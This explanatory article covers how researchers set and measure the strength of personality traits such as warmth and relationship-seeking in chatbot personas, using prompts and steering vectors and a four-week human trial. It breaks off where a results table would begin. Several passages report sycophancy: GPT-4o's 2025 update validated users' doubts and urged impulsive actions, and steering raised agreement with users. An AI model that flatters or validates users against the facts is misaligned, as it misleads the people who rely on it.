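# Finding the right dose of a personality trait in language model personas

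## What a dose of a personality trait is

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, so it can imitate almost any kind of speaker in it. In the second, called post-training, developers teach it to play one particular speaker, the helpful AI assistant.

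Researchers call such a character a persona. The field uses the word loosely, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) notes this before defining a persona as the traits, values and style that persist in everything one speaker writes. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what the person will write. A chatbot's persona is the consistent character and manner it shows users. Companies now shape it on purpose, and *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this shaping as a critical part of post-training in industry.

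A trait is one feature of a persona that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, such as warmth, agreeableness or proactivity. The dose of a trait is how strongly it is present in the model's behaviour. Suppose a user writes that their bread came out flat and asks what went wrong. Here is one answer at three doses of warmth:

| Dose of warmth | Reply |
|---|---|
| Low | The yeast was probably dead. Stir a teaspoon of it into warm water with a pinch of sugar. If there is no foam after ten minutes, buy new yeast. |
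| Middle | That's a letdown after all that kneading. My guess is dead yeast. Stir a teaspoon into warm water with a pinch of sugar, and if there's no foam after ten minutes, you need a new packet. |
| High | Oh no, after all the love you put into that loaf! Please don't be hard on yourself. I bet it's only the yeast. Stir a teaspoon into warm water with a pinch of sugar, and if there's no foam after ten minutes, get a new packet. I'm cheering for your next loaf already! |

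The advice is the same in all three. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) similarly separated content from manner in their training data. They rewrote chatbot replies to be warmer without changing what they communicated, and for comparison they made a cold set that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

Agreeableness is easiest to see when the user is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues used a test question in which the user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London. A model with a low dose of agreeableness says only that the capital is Paris. A model with a very low dose also criticizes sound plans. A model with a high dose praises the guess, or adds so much reassurance that the user may miss the correction. Agreement, flattery or validation that the facts don't warrant is called sycophancy.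 ChatGPT showed a large dose of it in April 2025, when an update to the model GPT-4o began validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Proactivity is how much a model does on its own initiative. When a user asks when the next train leaves, a model with a low dose gives only the time. A model with a slightly higher dose also mentions that the last train back leaves early. "Dots", the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026, have a much higher dose. They continue a user's tasks between conversations and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), text the user unprompted when they have an update that may be relevant.

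The dose of a personality trait is the average strength with which a model's replies express it. A single reply can't establish how warm a model is, because the same model with the same settings writes a somewhat different reply each time. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the dose at a control setting u as s(u) = E[J(q, y)], the mean grade over many questions and many replies, where J(q, y) grades from 0 to 100 how strongly reply y to question q expresses the trait. Individual replies vary around that mean. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the warmth and distance of a small model's replies, in which some replies stayed enthusiastic even at a fixed dose.

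### Dose and exposure

How often and how long people use a model is a separate quantity, exposure. Someone who chats once with a gushing model has had a high dose and little exposure. Someone who spends an hour a day with a reserved one has had the reverse. (Pharmacologists sometimes use "exposure" for the amount of a drug that reaches the body, so the word needs some care when moving between the two literatures.)

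Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied both the dose of a trait and people's exposure to it. The trait was relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour such as self-disclosure and simulated emotion by which an AI tries to form a social bond. Each participant got one of five doses, and some met the model once while others talked to it every weekday for four weeks. The researchers reasoned that intensity shapes how appealing something is at first, while repetition governs how the liking, and the wish for more, develop afterwards. If they are right, the best dose depends on the amount of exposure, and people might tire by the third week of the dose they liked best in the first conversation.

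### Four shapes of curve

A dose-response curve plots the dose on the horizontal axis and an outcome measured in users on the vertical axis. Researchers expect most curves to take one of four basic shapes, and what a developer should do depends on the shape.

The outcome may increase steadily with the dose of the trait. The developer should then set the dose as high as other considerations allow if the outcome is good, and as low as they allow if it is harmful. The outcome may instead rise and then level off. If extra politeness gains nothing past some point, for example, the sensible choice is the lowest dose on the plateau, because a higher dose can only add side effects. The outcome may also peak at a middle dose and then fall. This inverted U is the only case where "the right dose" has its everyday meaning. Finally, the trait may make no difference to the outcome, and the developer then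 has to choose the dose on other grounds.

One trait can produce several of these shapes, depending on which outcome is measured. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, belief that AI is actually conscious rose steadily with the dose, ratings of how engaging the model was peaked in the middle, and ratings of its helpfulness hardly changed. Detecting a bend in the curve takes at least three doses, because a study that tests only two, one on either side of a peak, can easily find a flat line.

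### Why every default is a dose

Human ratings do much to shape a model's traits. In the process OpenAI describes, engineers first train the model on examples of good replies. They then give it prompts and score its replies with reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some of the signals come from people, who choose between two replies or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Often a second model learns to predict these judgments and is used in place of the people. This preference training affects manner as well as content, because when raters choose the friendlier of two equally accurate replies, training makes the model slightly warmer. OpenAI believes this happened with agreeableness in April 2025, when a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down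 data probably helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

A developer who never thinks about warmth still releases a model with some amount of it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activity of three openly available models in their ordinary assistant role with the activity associated with 240 traits. Google's Gemma was closest to calm and methodical, while Meta's Llama was nearer to patient, diplomatic and supportive. Kirk and colleagues graded the replies of 100 models for relationship-seeking. On a scale where 0 is the unmodified Llama model they used and 1 is the strongest dose in their four-week trial, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, a level that probably few of the developers chose deliberately.

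Sometimes a company chooses the dose deliberately. In November 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's most-used model "warmer by default" with GPT-5.1. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), a user asks for relaxation tips. The old model opens by announcing a few simple, effective ways to ease stress, while the new one opens with "I've got you, Ron". Users can also set ChatGPT's warmth to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI still has to decide how warm the model is at each setting.

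These decisions affect many people, because the default model is the "daily driver" for hundreds of millions, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). When that model came out, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash. In September 2026, for example, some users complained that ChatGPT opened nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI instructed the model to use names less. By late November others were complaining that it never used their names, including one who had counted six conversations in which it didn't. According to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, an OpenAI employee then announced a fix and admitted that the company had "overcorrected". Complaints on Reddit and X are poor evidence of what the average user wanted, and nobody appears to have published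 a measurement. Still, each setting annoyed different people, and OpenAI had to choose one.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The term "dose" comes from medicine, and parts of the analogy are useful. The effect of a trait can reverse as the amount grows, just as a drug that helps at one dose can harm at a higher one. Traits can also have side effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer, the models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average.

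The comparison with a drug dose is weaker on units, because traits have no equivalent of the milligram. Researchers can strengthen a trait by intervening in a model's internal activity, but Jin and colleagues point out that the number they use to set the intervention's strength has no behavioural meaning of its own. To get an average grade of 60 out of 100 from one version of their system, they had to request a strength of about 1.22 for the trait "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucinating (making things up). The grade is a better unit than the strength, though it depends on the grading instructions and on the grader, in this case another language model. Comparing doses between laboratories is harder still. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering*, the dose values depended on which passage of text the researchers used for calibration, so the same figure from another set-up could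 mean a different amount of warmth.

Traits also have no natural zero. A reply without warmth isn't equivalent to a placebo, which contains none of the drug, because the reply is cold and people react to coldness. On the scale that Kirk and colleagues used, 0 is the model's default behaviour, which already has its own manner, and −1 is cold and formal. A trial of warmth can therefore compare doses only with each other or with some default.

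Unlike a patient who has swallowed a tablet, a chatbot user can change the dose partway through. The user can ask the model to talk like a close friend, or to stop doing so, and the next reply will usually comply. Since GPT-5.1, ChatGPT can offer to save a tone as a preference when a user keeps asking for it, and changes to the settings take effect in conversations already under way. Kirk and colleagues simulated requests of this kind in the middle of conversations. The persona's relationship-seeking moved by about four points on a ten-point scale when it came from written instructions to the model, but by under a quarter of a point when it came from a strong intervention in the model's internal activity. This stability is a large part of why they used the intervention in their trial.

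The dose can also change without anyone asking for it. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from their assistant persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem when patients skip their pills. Until someone has checked, it is probably safest to assume that a chatbot's users receive a different dose from the one its developer set.

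### The question

Three statistical terms come up in almost every study of doses. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to doses by chance, so the groups differ only in their dose and in chance variation. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Regression fits a formula to data to estimate how an outcome changes with one quantity, such as the dose, while holding others, such as age, constant.

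With these tools researchers can plot a curve and look for its highest point, but they still have to decide what the vertical axis measures. One candidate is appeal, meaning how much users like, enjoy or choose the model. Another is benefit, meaning what users gain by a standard other than liking it, such as accurate beliefs, better decisions or wellbeing. The April 2025 update seemed to appeal to users in small-scale tests, and OpenAI launched it on that evidence, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

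If the most appealing dose of a trait is also the most beneficial, a developer can find it by asking people what they like. Otherwise, better measurements of appeal will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong dose. For any trait, a developer therefore has to settle both how to find the best dose and whose measure of "best" to use.

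## Setting the dose and checking what users receive

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a developer adjusts a chatbot's warmth. The setting is what the developer controls directly, such as a prompt that asks for medium warmth or a multiplier of 0.5. The expressed dose is how much warmth graders find in the replies. The perceived dose is how much warmth users notice.

Users in a trial might like the model less at a warmth setting of 1 than at 0.5 for several reasons. They might dislike very warm chatbots. The method of control might have broken down at 1, making the replies less warm than those at 0.5. The replies might have been warmer but also garbled. Or users might have taken the extra warmth for sarcasm, and so perceived less of it than the graders did. A developer who saw only the settings and the ratings couldn't tell which of these was responsible.

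### Graded prompts

The simplest way for developers to set a dose is to ask for it, usually in a system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's first message. Extremes are easy to request, but a moderate level is harder because it is unclear how much warmth a phrase like "moderately warm" means, and because most earlier work on personality prompts aimed at the two ends of a trait.

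In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) wrote graded instructions called Trait Modulation Keys for the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each trait has a low, a medium and a high level, and each level has two pieces of text. The Personality Key describes the model's personality in sentences beginning with "You". At the low and high levels, it mostly uses adjectives that earlier research had tied to the trait. No such adjectives existed for the medium level, so the researchers adapted descriptions of how people with average or flexible levels of the trait behave. The Style Cues Key covers the surface of the writing, including tone, hedging, pace and punctuation. It is meant to keep the trait visible in ordinary replies, because earlier prompts sometimes changed a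 model's questionnaire answers more than its writing.

Five traits at three levels make 243 combinations. The researchers gave each one to GPT-4o, had the model fill in a 20-item personality questionnaire, and checked whether its average score for each trait fell in the intended third of the scale. It did in 1,122 of 1,215 cases, or 92.3%. All 93 misses were among the 405 cases where the trait was set to medium, so about 23% of the medium settings missed. The misses were small, at most half a point on a five-point scale, but a study looking for a peak in the middle depends most on its medium dose.

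Prompt levels also have an order but no fixed spacing, so "medium" may not lie halfway between "low" and "high" in the replies. Users rated the medium version best in the travel-planning experiment for which Rahman and Desai wrote the keys. But all five traits changed together in that experiment, so the resulting curve can't show which of them had the peak.

### Steering vectors

The other main method changes numbers inside the model while it writes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, which can be written h. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving h along the direction makes the replies warmer, or more sycophantic, or funnier. Researchers usually find and use such a direction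 in four steps:

1. They collect contrast examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each with 20 questions.
2. They run the model on the examples and record h at one layer.
3. They average h over the examples with the trait, average it over the examples without, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, v.
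4. While the model answers a user, they replace h at that layer with h + (multiplier × v).

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the warm examples average (3, 1) and the cold ones (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). For a token with h = (2, 2), a multiplier of 0.5 gives (3, 1.5) and a multiplier of 1 gives (4, 1). A multiplier of −1 gives (0, 3), which pushes the model towards coldness, and a multiplier of 0 leaves h unchanged.

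The multiplier can take any value, so researchers can set doses that are hard to describe in words. But multipliers have no common unit, because the size needed depends on the length of v, the size of h, and where in the model the researchers add the vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used multipliers of 2,000 on Google's Gemma and 200 on Alibaba's Qwen for the same purpose, because Qwen's activations were smaller at the chosen layer. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced gibberish at multipliers above 0.4, while Kirk and colleagues went up to 1 on another Llama of the same size.

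### Training and choosing a vector

Kirk and colleagues learned their vector v from pairs of replies, using a method called Bidirectional Preference Optimization, rather than by subtracting averages. Each of their 15,896 training examples had a question q, a relationship-seeking reply r_T and a relationship-avoiding reply r_O. Adding v should make r_T more probable and r_O less probable, and subtracting v should do the reverse. Training adjusts only v, not the model.

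To write this as a formula, let R_T be the probability of r_T with the vector divided by its probability without it:

R_T = P(r_T | h(q) + d·v) / P(r_T | h(q))

R_O is the same ratio for r_O. Here d is +1 or −1, chosen at random, so that training practises both adding and subtracting. The method looks for the v that makes this quantity as small as possible:

−E[ log σ( d · β · (log R_T − log R_O) ) ]

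E is the average over the examples and over d. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. If adding v doubles the probability of the relationship-seeking reply and halves that of the other, then R_T is 2, R_O is 0.5, and the quantity for that example is about 0.63. Without a vector, both ratios are 1 and the quantity is about 0.69. Training favours the change because it lowers the quantity.

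Training only adds or subtracts one whole copy of v. The formula doesn't guarantee that half a copy produces half the trait, so this has to be tested.

The team trained 32 candidate vectors, using two sizes of Llama model and various layers. They first tried multipliers from −20 to 20, and automated measures showed that the models were stable only between −2 and 2. GPT-4o then graded replies at nine multipliers within that range for relationship-seeking and for coherence, meaning whether a reply makes sense as an answer to the question. It also compared replies in pairs. The grading and comparisons produced 1.2 million scores in total.

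A useful vector has a steep slope, meaning that each step up in the multiplier makes a reply clearly more likely to be judged the more relationship-seeking one in a comparison. It should also do little damage to coherence. The team discarded every candidate that another beat on both measures, then chose the one with the highest combined score, weighting slope and coherence equally. The chosen vector acts at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

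They then ran the steered model on 12 standard benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, but they fell further at ±1.5. The operating range, within which the trait changes while the model stays coherent and capable, was therefore −1 to 1, a twentieth of the initial search range.

### The calibration study

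All of this evidence came from automated measures. To find out what people perceive, Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 UK adults before their main trials. Each participant read three ready-made conversations in random order, one each with a negative, zero and positive multiplier. They then held a live conversation with the model at one of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. Six scales measured relationship-seeking: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, impersonal to personal, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. Three more measured whether the text was coherent, clear and grammatical. Participants also said how much they liked the model, how engaging it was, and what they would pay for a month's access. In separate tasks, they ranked replies from most to least relationship-seeking,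 and chatted with four versions of the model at once before ranking them.

The researchers predicted in their preregistration that perceived relationship-seeking would rise linearly with the multiplier, coherence would suffer at the extremes, and liking would follow a curve. The linear trend was strong for perceived relationship-seeking (p < 0.001) but not significant for coherence. They chose five doses for the main trials: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

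This is the best available evidence that a multiplier can set a dose that people perceive. It also makes it much less likely that a later bend in the curve occurred because the vector stopped working at the top of the range. Two details weaken the evidence a little. The lack of a linear trend in coherence is weak reassurance, because coherence that fell equally at both ends would show no linear trend either, though the team also fitted curved models and models with a separate level for each multiplier, which can detect that pattern. Participants also met several doses within minutes of each other, which makes differences easier to notice, while each person in the main trials met only one.

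### Steering compared with prompting

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether they could have used prompts instead of steering. They wrote instructions for equivalent levels of relationship-seeking, gave them to Claude-3.7-Sonnet and GPT-4o, and had the same automated grader score the replies from 1 to 10. Increasing the steering multiplier by one unit raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points. The equivalent step in the prompts raised Claude's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.2 points on the same scale.

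A steep slope puts the doses further apart, which makes a difference in users' responses easier to detect. But the methods were tested on different models, and the gap between Claude and GPT-4o is larger than the gap between Claude and the steered Llama. Much of the result may come from how closely each model follows graded instructions, and newer models may do better.

Bas and Novak compared the methods on one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, across 50 behaviours. The two methods expressed personality traits about equally well, with steering scoring 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Playing Curie takes knowledge of her life and work, which a steering vector doesn't supply. Steering also made replies much less coherent, with an average score of 49.3 against about 88 for prompting, and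 the replies often strayed from the user's question. Bas and Novak chose their vectors and multipliers less carefully than Kirk and colleagues did, so the low coherence score is better evidence of the risks of careless steering than of the limits of the method.

The stronger argument for steering is that it keeps the persona stable. Kirk and colleagues found that when simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered persona barely changed, while the prompted ones shifted toward the requested manner. Llama without the vector shifted much as the prompted models did, so the stability comes from the vector, not from Llama.

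However, the team ran this test at ±1.5, outside the range they later used on people. At weaker multipliers, users may find it easier to talk the model into another style. At a multiplier of 0 there is no vector, so a participant could do the same. The main analysis therefore compares positive with negative multipliers and doesn't rely on the zero group.

Instructions can also override some steering vectors. Frising and Balcells steered a Llama model on the Big Five and found that extra context in the prompt easily overrode the effect. They added their vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Kirk and colleagues trained theirs to act on every input token and on conversations that already leaned toward or away from the trait. That may explain the difference, though nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly.

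### Why strong steering misbehaves

A small amount of the vector can make a model warmer, but a large amount makes its answers incoherent. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen strongly towards the role of a pacifist, it answered a question about water by repeating "the truth that is the truth".

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words, each text contains words from only one concept, and the language model has learned its training data perfectly. Each possible next word has a score M, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the word is after the examples with the trait than after the contrast examples. Steering changes a word's probability from p to a value proportional to p × e^(multiplier × M), scaled so that the probabilities of all words add up to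 1.

In an invented example with three words, a neutral word has M = 0, "friend" has M = 1 and "darling" has M = 2.

| Multiplier | Neutral word | "Friend" | "Darling" | Both warm words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |
| 6 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | over 99% |

As the multiplier increases, "friend" first takes probability from the neutral word, then loses it to "darling". A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of what the model is currently likely to write, and that average rises with the multiplier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of almost every word rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the words with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Words outside the target concept peak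 earlier than words inside it. The total probability of the target concept never falls and follows an S-shaped curve.

At moderate doses, the model is likely to use warm words, and its wording still varies. Above that range, warmth is at its maximum, but the model uses very few different words.

They also prove that steering always makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, the damage grows with the square of the multiplier, so doubling a small multiplier roughly quadruples the damage. This is one reason small doses seem to do almost no damage. Real language models rescale their activations before choosing a word, so when multiplier × v is much larger than h, only the direction of v remains and the output no longer depends on what the user asked.

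The proofs don't carry over directly to a trait like warmth, because warmth isn't a list of words and real texts mix many concepts. Still, the same patterns appeared in tests on eleven language models. Steering towards joy with a multiplier of 200 made "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" some of the most likely next words, whatever came before. The S-shape held in most cases. In some of the cases where it failed, punctuation marks had become the most likely tokens, and the output degenerated.

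Bas and Novak found a different pattern when they tried steering multipliers from 1 to 20. An automated grader scored each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait expression rose, peaked at a low to moderate multiplier and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Most behaviours followed this pattern, except for a few formatting behaviours that gained from stronger steering.

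The two findings can be reconciled because they rest on different measures. The S-shape describes the probability of words that belong to a concept, whereas a grader scores whole replies and may not find a reply warm if it repeats "darling" over and over. Expressed dose can therefore fall while the multiplier is still rising. If a trial's top multiplier lay beyond the point where expressed dose peaks, its "highest dose" group would get less of the trait than the group below, and the results would show an inverted U unrelated to users' tastes.

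Part of the trouble may be that ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt asking for sycophancy changed a model's activations strongly at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and points where the reply could go either way, and barely at others. They then trained steering methods that vary the strength from token to token. On Llama 3.1 8B, with coherence held at 80 out of 100, the average score for three traits rose from 89.0 with constant strength to 98.8 with varying strength.

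Where the vector is applied also matters. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced persona traits largely to three attention heads (small components) within one layer of each of two models. For humour in one of the models, the average trait score they could reach with coherence of at least 80 was 17.8 when they steered the layer's whole output and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. The operating range is therefore specific to a vector and method, and a better method can widen it.

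Researchers can't yet predict the range without running the model. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart a vector's two sets of examples lie and how well the vector works. More contrast examples helped. In their example of a vegan persona, vectors from larger sets could be used at higher multipliers before quality collapsed.

### Finding the multiplier for a target coherence

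Multipliers from different vectors aren't comparable, so a fair comparison needs a common standard. Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at equal coherence. A language model grades the coherence of each reply from 0 (nonsense) through 50 (confused rambling) to 100 (a reply that shows clear understanding of the question, even if it is wrong or nasty).

Their search works by halving. It begins with the range 0 to 10, tries the midpoint, and has the grader score a batch of replies. If average coherence is above the target, the multiplier can go up, so the search keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise it keeps the lower half. Here is how that might go for a target of 80, with invented scores:

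| Range | Multiplier tried | Coherence | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 35 | 0 to 5 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 72 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | 91 | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | 1.875 | 84 | 1.875 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 to 2.5 | 2.1875 | 78 | 1.875 to 2.1875 |

About ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. The last step is to estimate the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80 from the nearest results on either side. For example, if the trait scored 70 where coherence was 84 and 76 where coherence was 78, the estimate is 74, two-thirds of the way from 70 to 76.

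The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as the multiplier rises, which is roughly what Bas and Novak observed. It finds the top of the operating range, which is the highest multiplier that still meets a given standard of coherence. The dose that suits users may be well below it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first ruling out the multipliers at which the model visibly degenerates, then choosing among the rest with a limit on lost quality.

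For a trial with people, researchers can use the same halving method to target the expressed dose instead. To get five evenly spaced doses of warmth, they can search for the multipliers at which graders give trait scores of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, provided the score rises with the multiplier throughout the range. Evenly spaced multipliers give evenly spaced doses only if the score rises linearly with the multiplier.

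### Checks before a dose reaches people

The expressed dose should rise at every step in the kind of replies participants will read. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for checking these replies. Frising and Balcells asked a steered model to choose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, half of them outgoing and half reserved. Steering reliably shifted its choices but had little influence on its open-ended replies. Rahman and Desai's validation relies on questionnaires that the model filled in, so on its own it doesn't establish how much personality the model showed users in a conversation about a day in New York.

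Every dose should also pass a direct test of coherence and relevance, because standard benchmarks are not enough. Izawa and colleagues steered two models until their replies stopped making sense, yet scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona but one. A test of instruction-following and a measure of fluency also did not detect the early stages of the collapse. The human ratings and automated coherence grades in the work by Kirk and colleagues are therefore better evidence for their range than the 12 benchmarks are. Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, so a range that is safe for suppressing a trait may not be safe for amplifying it.

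Graders should also score traits that the researchers didn't mean to change, because these can change too. Sycophancy, for example, rose steeply as the relationship-seeking multiplier increased.

It also helps to check whether the effect comes from this particular vector or would come from any disturbance of the same size. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, make models less sycophantic, and ran ten random vectors at the same multipliers for comparison. The random vectors did almost nothing on Gemma, but on Qwen they also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely. The critical roles did only moderately better than the random average on Qwen, so some of their apparent effect there may have come from disturbing the model at all. They chose each multiplier on one half of their questions and measured its effect largely on the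 other half, because a multiplier chosen and tested on the same questions will look better than it is.

Researchers should check, at the multipliers they will use, that the dose stays steady over a conversation as long as those in the trial, even when the user asks for a different manner. A separate group of people should also rate the perceived dose at each setting. If they can't tell two neighbouring doses apart, the trial has fewer distinct doses than planned, and a bend in the dose-response curve between those two settings would be hard to interpret.

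## A four-week trial at five doses

Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested their five calibrated doses of relationship-seeking on people for four weeks. This trial provides much of the evidence on how people respond over time to different doses of a single trait.

### Design

The team recruited 2,028 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those recruited, 1,996 talked to the model at least once. The team randomly assigned each of them to a multiplier of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with 394 to 402 people at each dose.

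Participants were also randomly assigned a type of topic. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, picking from 25 topics that covered health, careers and relationships. The other half picked from 25 questions of UK policy, and the model argued in favour of the proposal. Half the participants, again chosen at random, talked to a model with memory. GPT-4o summarised each of their conversations, and the summaries were added to the model's prompt on later days. The other participants talked to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Combined with the five doses, these assignments produced 20 groups of about 100 people each.

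Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation, answered questions about the relationship every Friday, and filled in wellbeing questionnaires at the start and end of the month. About 91% of participants stayed until the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. If people who disliked the strongest dose had left early, the remaining ratings would have made that dose look better than it was.

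The team kept dropout low partly by paying participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks. This gave people a reason to keep using a tiresome chatbot that they would normally have abandoned after two days. The trial therefore measures how people respond to a fixed amount of exposure, and developers can't use it to predict how much people would use each dose if they weren't paid to continue.

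A separate study gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, with about 300 people at each dose, and questioned them again roughly a month later. Both studies assigned doses at random, so differences between doses within a study are good evidence of cause and effect. But people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so differences between the two studies could come from who signed up.

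Everyone talked to the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. The vector changed its humour, self-disclosure, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user all at once. It also raised sycophancy on an automated test, from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendlier manner from that of more agreement.

In their preregistered main comparison, the researchers subtracted the average outcome at the two negative doses from the average at the two positive ones. If average liking at the five doses from −1 to 1 were 55, 60, 66, 70 and 62 (invented numbers), the comparison would give 66 − 57.5, or 8.5 points in favour of relationship-seeking. This tests whether people prefer relationship-seeking to its opposite, but it doesn't show the drop from 70 to 62 at the highest dose. To see how outcomes changed with dose,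 the researchers also fitted curves, often cubic, across all five doses.

### Liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured liking, a form of appeal, after every conversation with two sliders from 0 to 100. One ran from "boring" to "engaging" and the other from "dislike" to "like".

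Over the month, people rated the positive doses an average of 7.4 points higher than the negative ones for likeability (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 5.4 points higher for engagingness (3.4 to 7.5). Both ratings peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. People preferred a slightly warm and sociable model to either a cold one or a very warm one.

The preference for positive doses held when the team compared only −0.5 with 0.5, or only −1 with 1, and when they adjusted for participants' age, income, religion and other characteristics. The doses were half a unit apart, so the position of the peak is less certain and could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. The shape of the curve is also a somewhat more exploratory finding, because the registered test only compared positive with negative doses. However, the team had predicted a curved relation for preferences in their calibration study.

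Participants also rated how helpful the model was, and the positive and negative doses differed by 0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3). A real average difference of more than two or three points either way is unlikely. Relative to the warmer models, the colder ones did slightly better in political debates than in emotional conversations. Topic had a larger effect than dose, with emotional conversations rated 4.3 points less helpful than political ones. Memory made no detectable difference to helpfulness, likeability or engagingness.

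### How liking changed over the month

After the first conversation, the positive doses scored 11 points higher than the negative ones on engagingness. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The researchers describe this as habituation, meaning that people respond less to something as they get used to it.

Habituation accounts for only part of the change. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session at the positive doses and rose by 0.19 at the negative ones, or about 3.2 and 3.6 points from the first session to the twentieth. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people finding the colder models more engaging over time.

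Both changes matter equally to a developer who compares personas in short tests, because a test that stopped after one conversation would have shown a lead more than twice as large as the one that remained a month later. Emotional topics also made the model 2.7 points more engaging than political topics did in the first session, but the average difference over the whole month was close to zero.

It is less clear whether the best dose changed. The team's formula lets the curve tilt over time but keeps its bend fixed. Because the tilt shifted in favour of lower doses, the fitted peak should drift downwards over the month, which fits the idea that people tire of an intense manner. But part of that drift comes from an assumption about the formula, and testing for it directly would require fitting a separate curve for each week.

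### Wanting

The trial measured wanting as attachment, mainly through a single weekly item on separation distress. Participants rated, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), whether they felt sad because their chats with the model were "finished this week". They also rated whether the model seemed to understand them, whether they relied on it between sessions or acted on its advice, and whether they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts. At the end of the month, they estimated how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future.

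The table gives the average effects in points on these 0–100 scales. The middle column compares positive with negative doses, and the last column compares emotional with political topics.

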